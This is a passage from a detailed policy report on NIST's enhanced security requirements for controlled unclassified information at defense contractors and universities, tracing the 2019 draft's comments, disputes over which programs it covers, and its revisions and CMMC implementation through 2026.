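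ND-ISAC recommended deleting 21 of the 33 requirements, either outright or as one option. It wanted to keep the substance of some of them, and proposed moving the two training requirements and the one on a trusted source for approved components into the baseline. Taken literally, this would have imposed them on all of the roughly 60,000 contractors instead of a few dozen, and could have cost the sector more than leaving them where they were.

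Opinions differed on the ban on outside devices. Jason McNew, the chief executive of Stronghold Cyber Security, expected it to cause havoc for an increasingly mobile workforce. He wrote that any policy of letting employees use their own devices "goes out the window with this one for sure", Johnson reported. He was right that the rule would end the use of personal devices, which was its purpose. But ND-ISAC's specialists rated its effect on users as only moderate and its value as high. McNew's complaint is also much weaker if coverage is narrow. The rule would apply to people who reach the critical program's systems, and a firm that isolated those systems could let everyone else keep using their own phones.

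The industry was more divided over deception. ND-ISAC wanted NIST to delete requirement 3.13.3e, which called for misleading attackers with decoys and false information, and warned that it would have a high impact on aviation, defense and manufacturing. It wrote that such techniques were costly and needed "extraordinary rules, controls, and attention to prevent risk and liability". In its specialists' experience, the government usually ordered them itself, through individual program contracts and for national security systems.

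NDIA took nearly the opposite view in comments to NIST on a later revision of the requirements. It called concealment and misdirection "cheap-to-implement" and said they materially reduced the exposure of imperfectly defended systems while raising attackers' costs. It wanted three requirements based on them moved into the baseline so that as many defense firms as possible would use them. NDIA believed most firms' security was quite flawed in practice, especially at smaller businesses and newcomers, and a decoy can catch an intruder who got in through one of those flaws.

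NDIA and ND-ISAC may have been thinking of different kinds of deception. A fake server costs little to set up and can't harm people who have no reason to open it. Planting false technical documents among real ones is riskier, because an engineer might build something from them. The draft's wording covered both, and firms could not tell from it how much deception would be enough. NDIA's later position suggests that ND-ISAC was wrong to want the whole requirement deleted, and that NIST could have answered many of ND-ISAC's concerns by saying that simple decoys would be enough.

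The higher-education associations objected that many of the requirements were "costly tactics and counterintelligence activity as opposed to defensive security measures", and questioned whether unclassified information justified them. They cited deception, deeper screening of staff, and surprise tests in which someone tries to trick employees into giving up access. They were unsure how such practices would affect universities, which depend on academic freedom. They suggested that the government could classify the information if it really needed this much protection.

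This suggestion has some merit. Officials had said that the material stolen from the Navy's contractor in 2018 would have been considered classified when combined, so classification might have been the right treatment for at least some of it. But classification would not have saved contractors money. Staff would have needed security clearances, and the work would have had to move to approved facilities and networks. Many university researchers could not have taken part. The enhanced requirements were a middle course between classification and the baseline requirements, and the associations' argument is stronger against particular measures than against having a middle course.

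### The government's replies

Ron Ross had already given NIST's answer to people who judged each measure by whether it would keep an attacker out. "The game is not lost after that initial penetration or breach," he said in NIST's announcement. "It's just beginning." On this view, a measure is worth having if it slows an intruder down, confuses them or makes them easier to find. But this test does not help a firm choose between measures, because almost anything that inconveniences an intruder would pass it. ND-ISAC was asking which measures would hinder an intruder enough to justify their cost.

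The Defense Department replied more bluntly. Katie Arrington, who led its new certification program, wanted contractors to stop putting price, deadlines and performance ahead of security. According to FCW (2019), she said that what the Department paid for something did not matter "if it's already been exfiltrated" (stolen). She added that it was pointless for a weapon to arrive on time if it was worthless by then, or to perform well if an adversary already had it.

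Arrington was talking about the culture of defense contracting, not particular comments on the draft. Her argument is persuasive as an answer to firms that considered security an optional extra. If a stolen design loses most of its military value, a few million dollars is cheap protection for a program that costs billions. But this assumes that the money prevents the theft. If ND-ISAC was right that some of the measures would do little against an APT, the Department could pay for them and lose the design anyway.

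Arrington also told a NIST advisory board in August that adversaries were not attacking the most important systems at the highest point but "going to the lowest tier to gain access". That makes affordability a harder problem. If attackers look for a critical program's secrets at its smallest suppliers, the Department has to protect those secrets there, but these firms are the least able to pay for an operations center or a second network. Exempting them would save money but leave that route open to attackers.

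The Department's expectation that few firms would be covered is a better answer to some of the objections than either official gave. It addresses the concern about total cost to the sector, and it means most small manufacturers would never need an operations center. It does much less for the covered firms, which would still face the full cost. Limiting the requirements to a few firms also would not make a weak measure more effective.

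Inside Government Contracts thought the Department could conceivably end up imposing the requirements on more than the expected 0.05 percent of its contractors. Mondaq's *NIST Proposes Enhanced Security Requirements for Certain Government Contractors* predicted that private companies with large volumes of sensitive data would increasingly demand the same protections from their own vendors, which would spread the cost to firms that had no critical program. Those vendors would have no legal duty to comply and could refuse such customers or charge them more. A federal agency's decision to designate a program is harder to refuse, and the draft set no limit on how many programs an agency could designate.

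## The dispute over who would be covered

In the summer of 2019, contractors could not tell from the draft whether they were among the few firms that NIST and the Defense Department meant to cover. The draft did not define "critical program", and for "high-value asset" it only referred readers to other documents. A firm would learn that it was covered from a contract or, at the earliest, from the solicitation for that contract. Lawyers writing on Mondaq could only advise companies to check their agreements once NIST had finished the document.

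A rule meant for perhaps 30 firms therefore worried many others. Johnson reported that "does this apply to me or my systems?" was among the most common questions in the comments. In a July 8 message to university security staff, *800-171B (Draft) comment period closes on 7/19*, Kelly (2019) asked whether any of them were working with data from a critical program or high-value asset. Without a definition, the staff would have had trouble answering. EDUCAUSE, where Kelly ran the cybersecurity program, was one of the five higher-education associations that later commented on the draft.

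### High-value assets

The term "high-value asset" comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which began a program in 2015 to find and protect the government's own most important systems. OMB's *Management of Federal High Value Assets* (2016) defined an asset as high-value if its theft, disclosure, alteration or destruction could significantly affect national security, foreign relations, the economy, or the public's confidence, liberties, health or safety. Each agency had to keep a list of these assets, and large agencies had to report theirs to the Department of Homeland Security every year, marking their ten highest priorities.

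Six months before NIST published its draft, OMB replaced this definition in a memorandum to agency heads, *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies by Enhancing the High Value Asset Program* (Mulvaney, 2018). Under the new definition, information or a system qualifies if it is of high value to the government or its adversaries, if an agency could not perform its essential functions in time without it, or if it is critical to the security of the civilian government as a whole. Agencies designate most of these assets, but OMB and Homeland Security can add others because of the assets' potential impact on national security.

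This policy was a poor fit for contractors. It covers "Federal information" and federal information systems, and a contractor's system counts as federal only if the contractor runs it on an agency's behalf. The draft dealt with contractors' own networks. COGR, EDUCAUSE, AAU, APLU and ACE pointed this out and asked how agencies would apply the high-value label outside government. Perhaps an agency could designate the information rather than the computer that holds it. But Mulvaney's instructions on assessing high-value assets covered only federal systems, so a contractor could not have learned from them what to expect.

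The policy also excludes national security systems, including those critical to military and intelligence operations. Much of what the Defense Department most wanted to protect was connected to these systems, so "critical program" was probably the more important term for defense contractors.

The associations also feared that agencies might treat "adversary and criminal interest" as a sufficient reason to impose the enhanced requirements. That phrase appears in the 2016 memorandum, which Mulvaney had since rescinded, as one of nine criteria for ranking assets that an agency had already identified. The new policy gave the associations better grounds for concern, because high value to an adversary is enough by itself under its first category. A foreign intelligence service may value a great deal of university research.

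### Critical programs

The Defense Department had been using similar words for years. Aftergood (2008), in *Protecting “Critical Program Information” Within DoD*, described new guidelines for protecting the most sensitive technology in the Department's research and weapons programs. Critical program information was anything that, if an adversary obtained it, could, for example, seriously reduce a weapon's effectiveness, shorten its useful life in combat, or let the adversary copy or defeat the weapon.

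The Department's 2015 instruction, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection*, shortened the definition to the elements of a US capability that give the military a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine American military preeminence. The heads of the military services and defense agencies are responsible for identifying these elements, and each program has a program protection plan that describes how it will protect them. The examples in the instruction are software algorithms and particular pieces of hardware. *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from DAU, the Department's training university for acquisition staff, excludes financial and logistics information, personal data and unmodified commercial products.

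These rules identify sensitive parts of a program but do not determine whether the program itself is critical. The Department also used the term "critical program information" inconsistently. According to slides for an NDIA (2023) conference, more than 100 Department documents use the term, with several definitions among them.

The Department also kept lists of whole programs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, traced their history in *DOD Critical Technologies* (2021). From 1980 to 2011 the Department published a list of militarily critical technologies, which began as a guide to export licensing and grew into a compendium of the world's science and technology. A Pentagon office then compiled a classified list of critical programs and technologies from names the services and agencies submitted. The Department released one edition of that list in May 2019,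 a month before NIST published the draft.

That list was the closest thing to an answer to the contractors' question, but contractors could not consult it, and some officials who needed it did not have it. According to GAO, the three military departments received the 2019 list, but the offices in charge of anti-tamper protection and foreign military sales did not formally receive it. Neither did the Departments of State, Commerce and the Treasury. The military departments forwarded the list by email but could not ensure that it reached every program office. Navy officials said it was too vague to guide protection directly, and Army officials worried that sending it too widely would be a security risk.

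In February 2020 a Pentagon task force began to replace this process. It told the services and agencies to rank their programs at three levels by how much a loss would harm military missions or the national defense strategy. They also had to name the part that needed protection, so if only one sensor on a weapon was critical, only that sensor would go on the list. A contractor that made the weapon's seats or wiring would then have had less reason to worry. But by August 2020 only the Joint Staff and DARPA had finished.

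NIST eventually defined a critical program in a footnote to the final standard, published in February 2021. Ross and colleagues wrote that the meaning could vary between organizations and gave the Defense Department's definition as an example. The Department considered a program critical if it "significantly increases capabilities and mission effectiveness" or extends the expected useful life of an essential system. The wording resembles the 2008 definition, but it refers to the benefit from success instead of the harm from a loss. The Department pays for most weapons programs because it expects them to increase its capabilities, so the new wording excludes far fewer programs, and a contractor could read the footnote and still not know whether its program qualified.

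Draft NIST SP 800-171B left the choice of programs to the agencies that impose the requirements. NIST had good reason for this, because it did not know which weapons mattered most and had no authority over the Pentagon's priorities. But it could have required, or at least recommended, a process for agencies to follow when choosing, as many commenters wanted.

### The universities' objections

Universities were mainly concerned that agencies would apply the requirements to open research and that applicants would find out too late. Roger Wakimoto, a vice chancellor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), raised both concerns. UCLA won hundreds of millions of dollars in federal research funding in 2017. Wakimoto wrote that the requirements "may inflict unintended consequences on fundamental research", and that it was unclear whether they applied to basic research or to academic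 institutions at all, Johnson reported.

Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A 1985 presidential directive, National Security Decision Directive 189, made classification the government's means of controlling such research when national security requires it. In an earlier letter to NIST about the baseline, AAU and COGR quoted the directive's rule that "no restrictions may be placed" on the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, except as US statutes provide. The five associations argued in 2019 that applying the enhanced requirements to such research would violate the directive. They listed fields that interest foreign adversaries, including artificial intelligence, medicine, genetics and agriculture, and worried that each agency would decide for itself which projects in those fields were critical.

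The enhanced requirements applied only where there was CUI, however, and research intended for open publication usually involves none. The associations themselves made this argument a year later in comments on a Defense Department rule (COGR, EDUCAUSE, AAU, APLU and ACE, 2020). They wrote that once the Department has determined that a project is fundamental research, the project by definition involves no covered defense information, and the CUI requirements do not apply. If so, the 2019 draft did not threaten those projects either. The risk was greater for projects without such a determination, for those that mix open research with restricted data, and for work funded by other agencies, which the Defense Department's determinations do not cover. The government would have given up little if NIST had added a sentence exempting fundamental research, because it would mostly have restated the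 existing position.

The complaint about late notice was stronger. Universities often receive contracts with terms that do not fit the work, and they negotiate to have those terms removed. They could not do this with the enhanced requirements if the agency was serious about them, and they could not build the necessary defenses in the few weeks before signing. A research group might spend months on a proposal, win the award, and then have to turn it down. Wakimoto and the associations both asked that agencies be required to state in funding announcements whether the requirements would apply.

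The request was modest, because an agency already has to decide whether the requirements apply before it signs a contract, and would only have to decide sooner. Deciding early would work less well for broad announcements that invite researchers to propose their own ideas, because the agency may not know what information a project will involve until it reads the proposal. It could still warn applicants that some awards might carry the requirements.

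The associations also called case-by-case designation "subjective and ad hoc", and preferred something like the government's public registry of CUI categories. Fixed categories would let a university check years ahead whether its work would be covered, but they would also cover far more work. If "sonar test data" were a listed category, every contractor with such data would need the enhanced protections, including those working on old or minor systems. NIST tied the requirements to programs because attackers are more likely to pursue the same kind of information when it belongs to an important program. This kept the number of covered firms small but made coverage harder to predict.

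Universities seem to have become less worried later. When NIST published the final standard in February 2021, Cummings (2021), who had been EDUCAUSE's contact for the 2019 letter, told university colleagues in *student systems and NIST 800-171* that critical programs and high-value assets generally meant Defense Department projects facing advanced attackers, and that the standard would not apply to student financial aid. This was one adviser's reading, and the standard did not prevent other agencies from using it.

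### Industry's request for a way to settle disputes

ND-ISAC put designation first among the concerns in its letter because companies had to know which of their systems might be covered before they could design or modify them. It asked NIST to define "critical program" and "high value asset" and to make clear that the requirements applied only where CUI belonged to a designated program or asset.

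It also wanted an "adjudication process", with a timeline and possibly arbitration, for NIST publications that agencies insert into contracts. The draft offered no way to challenge a designation. A company that thought an agency had labeled a routine program critical could negotiate, charge more or decline the work. A bidder can protest the terms of a solicitation under procurement law, but without a definition of "critical", it is hard to prove that a program does not qualify.

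ND-ISAC sent this request to the wrong body, since NIST does not write or enforce defense contracts. The Department would also have resisted letting an arbitrator decide which weapons matter most to national security. An appeal on narrower questions would have been more realistic. A company could have asked a senior official to confirm that its program was on the Department's list, or that a particular server handled the program's CUI. Neither question would have required publishing the list, which would have shown foreign intelligence services where to look.

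Contractors and universities mostly feared that agencies would apply the enhanced requirements too broadly, but funding gave agencies a reason to leave some programs out. Military officials told GAO that individual program offices would have to fund the protection of listed programs, and that they might struggle to pay for measures missing from their approved cost estimates. Such an office has an incentive to omit the enhanced requirements from a contract even when its program warrants them.

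### Attackers and the lowest tier

Katie Arrington's remark that adversaries were targeting the lowest tier of suppliers pointed to a different weakness in a narrow rule. Johnson's report of the remark included no figures. The best-known theft of the period does not clearly support it, because the company that lost the Sea Dragon data in 2018 was working for a Navy research center and was not obviously a distant supplier. But the reasoning is plausible, since a large contractor and a small machine shop may hold the same drawing, and the shop is usually easier to break into.

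An attacker can use a small supplier in two ways, and the draft dealt with them differently. Suppose the sensor company from the earlier example sends a drawing of the submarine sensor's housing to a 12-person machine shop. An attacker might steal the drawing from the shop. Because the shop holds CUI from a critical program, the enhanced requirements should apply to it if they are in its contract. An attacker might also take over the email account of a supplier that has no such information, perhaps the firm that services the sensor company's printers, and use it to send the company's engineers a malicious file. The enhanced requirements would not apply to the printer firm, however well agencies chose their programs, so the sensor company has to defend itself by isolating and closely monitoring its own network.

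The draft restricted the number of programs, but not the size or number of firms in each, so it spared small firms only if they did not handle important information. A major weapons program can have hundreds of suppliers. If even a few dozen of them received its sensitive drawings, that program alone would account for all the contractors the Department expected to be covered, which it estimated at fewer than one in 2,000. The estimate is plausible only if the Department expected to designate very few programs or to keep their most sensitive information within a handful of firms.

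The draft left contract writers to choose between burdening the small firms that held such drawings and leaving the drawings less protected at those firms.

### How the duty passes to subcontractors

The Department's standard security clause extends the baseline requirements down the supply chain. For example, if the machine shop sends the housing drawing to a plating firm, the plating firm should receive the clause too.

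The enhanced requirements had no equivalent mechanism. They depended on an agreement with a federal agency, but a subcontract is between two private firms. In the final standard, Ross and colleagues addressed this briefly, writing that agencies would deal with subcontractors "in consultation with nonfederal organizations". For the housing drawing, the Navy would first have to decide that the requirements should extend beyond the sensor company. The sensor company would then have to recognize that the drawing was CUI from the critical program, write the requirements into the machine shop's subcontract, and tell the shop to do the same with the plating firm.

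This chain can fail at the first step. The Inspector General's audit had found that contracting offices did not consistently mark CUI. If the Navy sends the sensor company an unmarked specification, the company may copy parts of it into the housing drawing without realizing they need protection. A program office that never received the Department's list of critical programs might also leave out the enhanced requirements.

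It can also break lower down the supply chain, where the government checked least. The Government Contractor's *Guerrillas Of The NIST* (2019) reports that in January 2019 the Department told its contract management agency to examine whether contractors and their "Tier 1 Level Suppliers" were complying with the security clause. The agency would do this when it reviewed contractors' purchasing, and the government could withhold payments over a serious failing. Tier 1 suppliers deal directly with the main contractor, so in the example the review would reach the machine shop but not the plating firm, which holds the same drawing. It would mostly miss the lowest tier, where Arrington said adversaries were looking. The agency could still ask how a contractor managed security requirements further down its supply chain, but it would learn more about the contractor's procedures than about the plating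 firm's computers.

A contractor may also impose the requirements on subcontractors that don't need them. It risks penalties if it omits them from a subcontract that needed them, so its lawyers may prefer to put them in every subcontract on the program. EDUCAUSE, COGR, AAU and APLU (2020) raised a related concern about the Department's certification program, noting that prime contractors often hire university researchers to do fundamental research on defense projects. A laboratory that received no CUI could then face requirements meant for the engineers who designed the weapon. According to a summary on Policy Commons, ACE, AAU, APLU, COGR and EDUCAUSE (2024) welcomed the Department's general recognition that fundamental research was different, but in February 2024 they were still asking for clarity about such borderline cases.

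The sensor company could avoid part of the problem by sending its suppliers less information. The machine shop needs the housing's dimensions and material, but not the name of the submarine, the sensor's range or the drawings of the parts inside. Without those details, the file might reveal little to a thief, and the Navy might agree that it needs only baseline protection. This works for simple parts, but not for a small firm that invented the sensor's most important component, because that firm created the information and needs it to do its job.

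## From draft to final standard, 2020 to 2026

NIST published a revised draft on July 6, 2020, eleven months after the first comment period closed, and renumbered it SP 800-172. It published the final version on February 2, 2021, and replaced it with Revision 3 on May 13, 2026. NIST skipped Revisions 1 and 2 so that the number would match the newest version of the baseline.

The higher-education associations had asked for a second, longer round of comments. NIST held a second round on the 2020 draft, but it lasted 46 days, only two more than the first.

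| | June 2019 draft | July 2020 draft | Final, February 2021 | Revision 3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requirements | 33 | 34 | 35 | 115 (a vendor's count) |
| Title names critical programs and high-value assets | Yes | No | No | No |
| Text limits the requirements to them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the CUI must relate to them | "Contained in" | "Associated with" | "Associated with" | "Associated with" |

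ND-ISAC had recommended deleting 21 of the 33 original requirements. In 2020 NIST kept all 33 subjects and added a requirement to verify that critical software works correctly, for example by proving mathematically that it has a certain property. This was an odd addition after a summer of complaints about exotic measures, and Ross and colleagues conceded that such proofs take a long time and would suit only "very limited uses". NIST also split an existing requirement, on making systems harder for an attacker to predict, in two, which brought the total to 35.

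The figure for Revision 3 comes from the *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center*, a page by ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents. The figure is plausible because the requirements chapter grew from 21 pages in the 2021 edition to 70 in Ross and colleagues' September 2025 draft.

### The limit after it left the title

The 2019 draft's title ended with "Enhanced Security Requirements for Critical Programs and High Value Assets". In 2020 NIST shortened this to *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, and both later editions kept the shorter title. Someone who saw only the new title could think the requirements applied to all CUI. NIST gave no reason for the change. It is very unlikely to have been a response to ND-ISAC, which had asked NIST to make the limit on their scope clearer.

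The limit was already in the 2019 draft, so it was not a concession to commenters, and it remained after the title changed. In the 2021 edition, Ross and colleagues kept both of the draft's conditions: a link to a critical program or high-value asset, and an agency mandate in a contract or other agreement. The abstract of Revision 3 also includes both. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Enhances Final Draft of NIST SP 800-172, Enhanced Security Requirements* (2020) reported that the Defense Department still expected the requirements to affect fewer than one percent of its contractors.

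NIST did change some of the wording around it. In 2019 the requirements covered CUI "contained in" a critical program or high-value asset, as Kelly told university security staff. The newer phrase, "associated with", fits contractors better, because a drawing on a machine shop's server is not obviously contained in a Navy program. It is also looser, so an agency could use it to cover a supplier's test data that is only distantly connected to the program.

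The 2021 edition also made clear that the requirements apply to services that handle the CUI or protect the system, including services from other companies. A small contractor that hires outside security analysts for the night shift therefore needs a provider that meets the requirements, which limits its choice of providers and probably raises the price.

Another passage, in both the 2020 and 2021 texts, lets agencies apply the enhanced requirements to components that offer "a direct attack path" to the protected ones, for instance through a trust relationship between the two systems. At the sensor company in the earlier example, the requirements could then cover an office server that neither holds nor protects the submarine drawings, if the enclave accepts connections from it.

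Both texts state that the publication "does not provide guidance on which organizational programs or assets" are critical or high-value. They leave that decision to whoever imposes the requirements, and give no guidance on which threats would justify imposing them. The 2021 edition gives agencies a four-step checklist: select the requirements, fill in their blanks, write guidance for the contractor if desired, and put everything in the contract. The checklist starts after the agency has decided that a program is critical, the decision contractors most wanted NIST to explain.

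### Four contested requirements

NIST's main change to the requirements was to add organization-defined parameters. These are blanks to be filled in for each contract, such as a frequency or a list of systems. The table compares four of the requirements that contractors and universities disputed in 2019.

| Requirement | June 2019 draft | Final, February 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations center (3.6.1e) | "Full-time" | Operates for a period left blank | Given a parameter |
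| Refresh (3.14.4e) | "At least twice annually" | Systems and frequency both left blank | Given two parameters |
| Isolation (3.13.4e) | "Physical and logical" | Physical, logical or both, with the techniques left blank | Softened and given parameters |
| Outside devices (3.1.2e) | Only resources "owned, provisioned, or issued by the organization" | Same limit | Kept |

All four had reached their final wording by July 2020, so the second round of comments could affect only the explanations that accompany them.

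For the operations center, an agency can now write "24 hours a day, seven days a week" in the blank, or only weekday business hours. In NIST's explanation of the requirement, Ross and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such a center "often operates 24 hours per day", then changed "often" to "in some instances" in 2021. A contractor that staffed only a day shift might need two analysts instead of five, but nobody would be watching at night. NIST did not add the universities' idea of letting software do some of the analysts' work, and the explanation still describes a center staffed by skilled people.

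The blanks in the refresh requirement address the universities' complaint about laboratory instruments, because an agency can leave a mass spectrometer off the list of systems. But it can also ask for a refresh every month. NIST's only advice on frequency is to refresh often enough to stop an attack from spreading, but not so often that the system becomes unstable.

ND-ISAC got almost exactly the isolation wording it proposed. A firm whose contract requires only logical isolation can separate the CUI with software on its existing equipment and avoid the second set of servers that made the 2019 version so expensive.

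The 2021 edition also confirms that a contractor may limit the enhanced requirements to an isolated enclave, which the higher-education associations had been unsure of in 2019. Ross and colleagues wrote that a subnetwork behind a firewall can be enough, and that this avoids raising the rest of the organization's security beyond what it needs.

NIST kept the ban on outside devices, so an engineer visiting from a partner company still needs a laptop from the contractor. NIST says outside equipment makes it harder to check a device's condition before letting it connect. The 2020 draft exempted service providers that a federal agency had approved, but the final version dropped that exemption. The ban was probably the easiest of the four to defend, since ND-ISAC's own specialists had rated its security value as high.

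NIST treated many other requirements the same way as the one for an operations center. It replaced the response team's 24-hour deadline and the yearly frequency of penetration tests with blanks. In the 2020 draft, 19 of the 34 requirements had at least one blank or a choice between options, and 24 of the 35 did in the final version.

A later addition to the requirement for deceiving attackers lets an agency specify the means, so it can ask for a few fake servers and no false documents. If a contractor plants false CUI, the 2021 explanation calls for a plan to limit the chance that authorized users will come across it. This addresses the concern that an engineer might build something from a false drawing.

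The federal agency sets the organization-defined parameters, not the contractor, as the name might suggest. NIST advises the agency to coordinate the values with the contractor because they may depend on how the contractor's systems work. NIST accepted the need for flexibility but gave most of it to the agency, while ND-ISAC had wanted it for the contractor. An agency can still require a full-time center and two refreshes a year, so the parameters will reduce a contractor's costs only if the agency chooses less demanding values.

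### Choosing from the list

Agencies also decide which requirements to use. Ross and colleagues wrote in both 2020 and 2021 that there was "no expectation" that agencies would select every one. An agency is supposed to choose based on its mission and its continuing assessment of the risks. When NIST (2021) announced the final version, it described the requirements as those "identified and selected by a federal agency".

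The July 2020 draft referred to "an agreed-upon set" of requirements, which suggested that the contractor would help select them. The final version dropped "agreed-upon" but added advice to coordinate with the contractor on filling in the blanks in the requirements. A firm might therefore discuss how often to refresh its servers, but it would have less basis for arguing that it should not have to refresh them.

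To help agencies select requirements, NIST warned that some depend on others and recommended a balance among keeping intruders out, limiting the damage they do, and surviving an attack. It also labeled each requirement with its expected effects on an attacker. Refreshing a system, for example, should remove an intruder's hidden software and shorten the time available for an attack.

NIST labels two requirements "No direct effects". One calls for using advanced analytics to predict risks, and the other for documenting the reasons for security choices. ND-ISAC had rated the documentation requirement as low in cyber value, and NIST's label partly supports that rating, although good records can help a firm improve its defenses later.

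The labels partly answer ND-ISAC's question about which measures would hinder an intruder enough to justify their cost. But they come from NIST's own framework for resisting attacks, not from tests on contractors' networks, and they do not show how large any effect would be. An agency that could afford only one of the two-person rule and a decoy network would learn from the labels how each might work, but not which would stop more thefts.

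### How far NIST met the objections

The clearest evidence that comments changed the text is NIST's note to reviewers in the July 2020 draft. In it, NIST attributed the updated guidance on scope and the "more flexible requirements selection approach" to "feedback received during the public comment period". NIST also said it had put blanks in certain requirements, apparently in response to the same feedback.

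The note does not link edits to individual commenters. The new isolation wording is so close to ND-ISAC's proposal that ND-ISAC probably had some influence, but other commenters may have asked for the same thing.

There is less evidence of what prompted the changes made between July 2020 and February 2021. NIST thanks commenters in the final version but does not list what they improved. It added the advice on isolated domains, the coordination of blanks and the safeguards for false documents after the second round of comments, which may or may not have been the reason. NIST did not attribute the new title to comments either.

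Critics won the most changes where the draft had fixed numbers or rigid wording. NIST dropped the full-time center, the twice-yearly refresh and the demand for both kinds of isolation as general rules, although an agency can restore any of them in a contract. In the 2021 edition, NIST also says that some requirements may be too difficult or expensive for an organization to meet on its own. It suggests using outside providers for tasks such as monitoring systems and hunting for intruders, but does not say who should pay.

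The universities got much less of what they wanted on coverage. The final version defines "critical program" only through an example in a footnote, and none of NIST's four steps for agencies includes early notice or an appeal. The universities also wanted examples of equally effective alternatives to the requirements. The final version still allows such alternatives, but leaves it to agencies to provide detailed guidance on meeting the requirements.

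NIST does not write agencies' contracts, but it could have advised agencies to tell bidders about the requirements early. Universities could at least see from the 2019 draft that a covered project would need a full-time operations center and two refreshes a year. The 2021 edition made late notice a bigger problem because it left the hours and the frequency blank, so universities have to wait for an agency to fill them in.

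### Several customers, several standards

The blanks also create a difficulty for a firm that works for more than one agency, because each agency can fill them in differently. Suppose the sensor company wins an Air Force contract for a second critical program. The Navy requires an operations center that runs at all hours, one refresh a year and logical isolation. The Air Force accepts a center that runs only on weekdays but requires a refresh every three months and physical isolation.

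If the company keeps both programs in one enclave, it must run the center around the clock, refresh the machines four times a year and physically isolate them. Neither agency asked for all three, and each could reasonably object to paying for the other's demands. The company could instead build two enclaves and meet each contract exactly, but it would need two sets of equipment and procedures, and its analysts would have to remember which rules applied where.

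Where a blank calls for a number of hours or a frequency, a firm can satisfy all its customers by meeting the strictest value. Other blanks call for lists, such as sources of threat intelligence or methods of checking software, and a firm with two customers may have to do everything on both lists. Agencies also choose which requirements to apply, so two agencies that each select 20 of the 35 could together impose all 35 on a shared network.

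Fixed numbers would avoid this, but they would bring back the 2019 complaint that one rule suited neither a large aircraft maker nor a university laboratory. NIST could have struck a better compromise by suggesting a default value for each blank and asking agencies to explain any departure from it. Firms could then have prepared for the defaults, and agencies could still have made exceptions for unusual equipment. A single department can get some of this benefit by using one set of values in all its contracts, but it cannot bind other departments.

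Revision 3 could widen the differences between contracts, because agencies now have about three times as many requirements to choose from. In the September 2025 draft, Ross and colleagues said they had removed outdated and redundant requirements and added others based on recent intelligence and data from real attacks. They also added groups of requirements on planning, acquiring systems and services, and managing supply-chain risk. When NIST released the final text, it highlighted expanded requirements for access control, network segmentation, equipment tracking and supply-chain security.

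NIST also reworded the requirements to match its catalog for federal agencies, so a contractor cannot assume that the 2021 wording on isolation or outside devices still applies under Revision 3. In the draft, NIST tried to make the requirements more specific and easier to assess, and it gathered all the organization-defined parameters in one appendix. Such a list makes it easier to find where two contracts conflict, but it does not resolve the conflicts.

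Far fewer organizations took part in this revision than in 2019. NIST's *Public Comments Received Draft SP 800-172 R3* lists 16 submissions on the first draft, from November 2024, and 15 on the second, compared with 45 on SP 800-171B. The five higher-education associations did not comment on either draft, but the defense industry commented through NDIA, the Aerospace Industries Association and the contractor RTX.

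Several government bodies also commented, including the Navy, an Air Force office, the Department of Energy and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. An agency that comments does not necessarily plan to impose the requirements. But if the Department of Energy adopted them, it could fill in their blanks without regard to the Navy's choices, and a contractor working for both would have to reconcile the results.

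NIST kept the agencies' discretion in the final text. The abstract of Revision 3 states that the requirements apply "only when selected and required by federal agencies" and that NIST does not expect agencies to select them all. NIST added both statements to the abstract after the comment period on the September 2025 draft, without attributing them to any comment.

Two days after the release, the law firm Wiley stressed in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) that contractors should be able to identify their CUI and have plans for Revision 3 even before the Pentagon's certification program adopts it. Identifying CUI is useful under any version, but planning for the rest is harder because contractors do not yet know which of the new requirements an agency will select or how it will specify the details those requirements leave open.

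## Putting the limit into contracts through certification, 2020 to 2026

NIST's final text applied to contractors only once an agency wrote it into their contracts. The Defense Department planned to do this through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. Under CMMC, the Department sets a security level for each contract, and a firm must show that it meets that level before it can win the contract. The Department no longer wanted to rely on firms to vouch for themselves, so it announced the program in 2019, the same year contractors were disputing NIST's draft.

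### From five levels to three

The first version of CMMC, which had five levels, took effect on November 30, 2020, through a Department of Defense interim rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020). Level 1 consisted of 15 basic safeguards. Level 3 combined the 110 baseline requirements with 20 further practices, Level 4 added 26 more, and Level 5 another 15. Levels 4 and 5 drew on NIST's 2019 draft.

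NIST let agencies choose requirements for each contract. CMMC instead set one list for everyone at a given level, and the interim rule had private assessors check firms at every level. A company hired by the contractor would therefore have judged whether the contractor's defenses could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

The Department also decided that a firm needed its certificate by the time of award. Firms might not have had time to get certified if the Department had required the certificate with the bid, and waiting until after the award risked stalling the work if the winner never reached the required level. The solicitation would state that level, which gave universities roughly the early notice they had asked NIST for in 2019. But a few months between solicitation and award is little time to build an isolated network.

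The interim rule estimated that the program would cost about $6.5 billion a year in 2016 dollars, nearly all of it paid by contractors. The rule drew about 750 comments, and in March 2021 the Department began an internal review. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), contractors had objected to the program's complexity, the number of requirements and the cost of meeting them, and most of all to the cost of independent assessments. Many of the objectors were small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the defense industry.

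The Department of Defense announced a simpler program in November 2021 and completed it three years later in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). It cut the five levels to three, dropped practices that did not come from NIST standards, and let some firms assess themselves. The Department said in a press release that having fewer levels would simplify the process for small and medium-sized businesses.

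| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic safeguards | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 baseline requirements | The firm itself or a private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that needs more protection against APTs | The same 110, plus 24 enhanced requirements | Government staff, every three years, after a private assessor has checked the 110 |

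GAO reports that firms at Level 2 could not assess themselves if their CUI was defense-related, so most would have needed a private assessor.

### What Level 3 required

The Department chose the 24 enhanced requirements at Level 3 from the 35 in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. It made one selection for all its Level 3 contracts, so the Navy and the Air Force could no longer use CMMC to impose different selections on the same company. A firm hoping to win critical work could also start preparing before a solicitation appeared.

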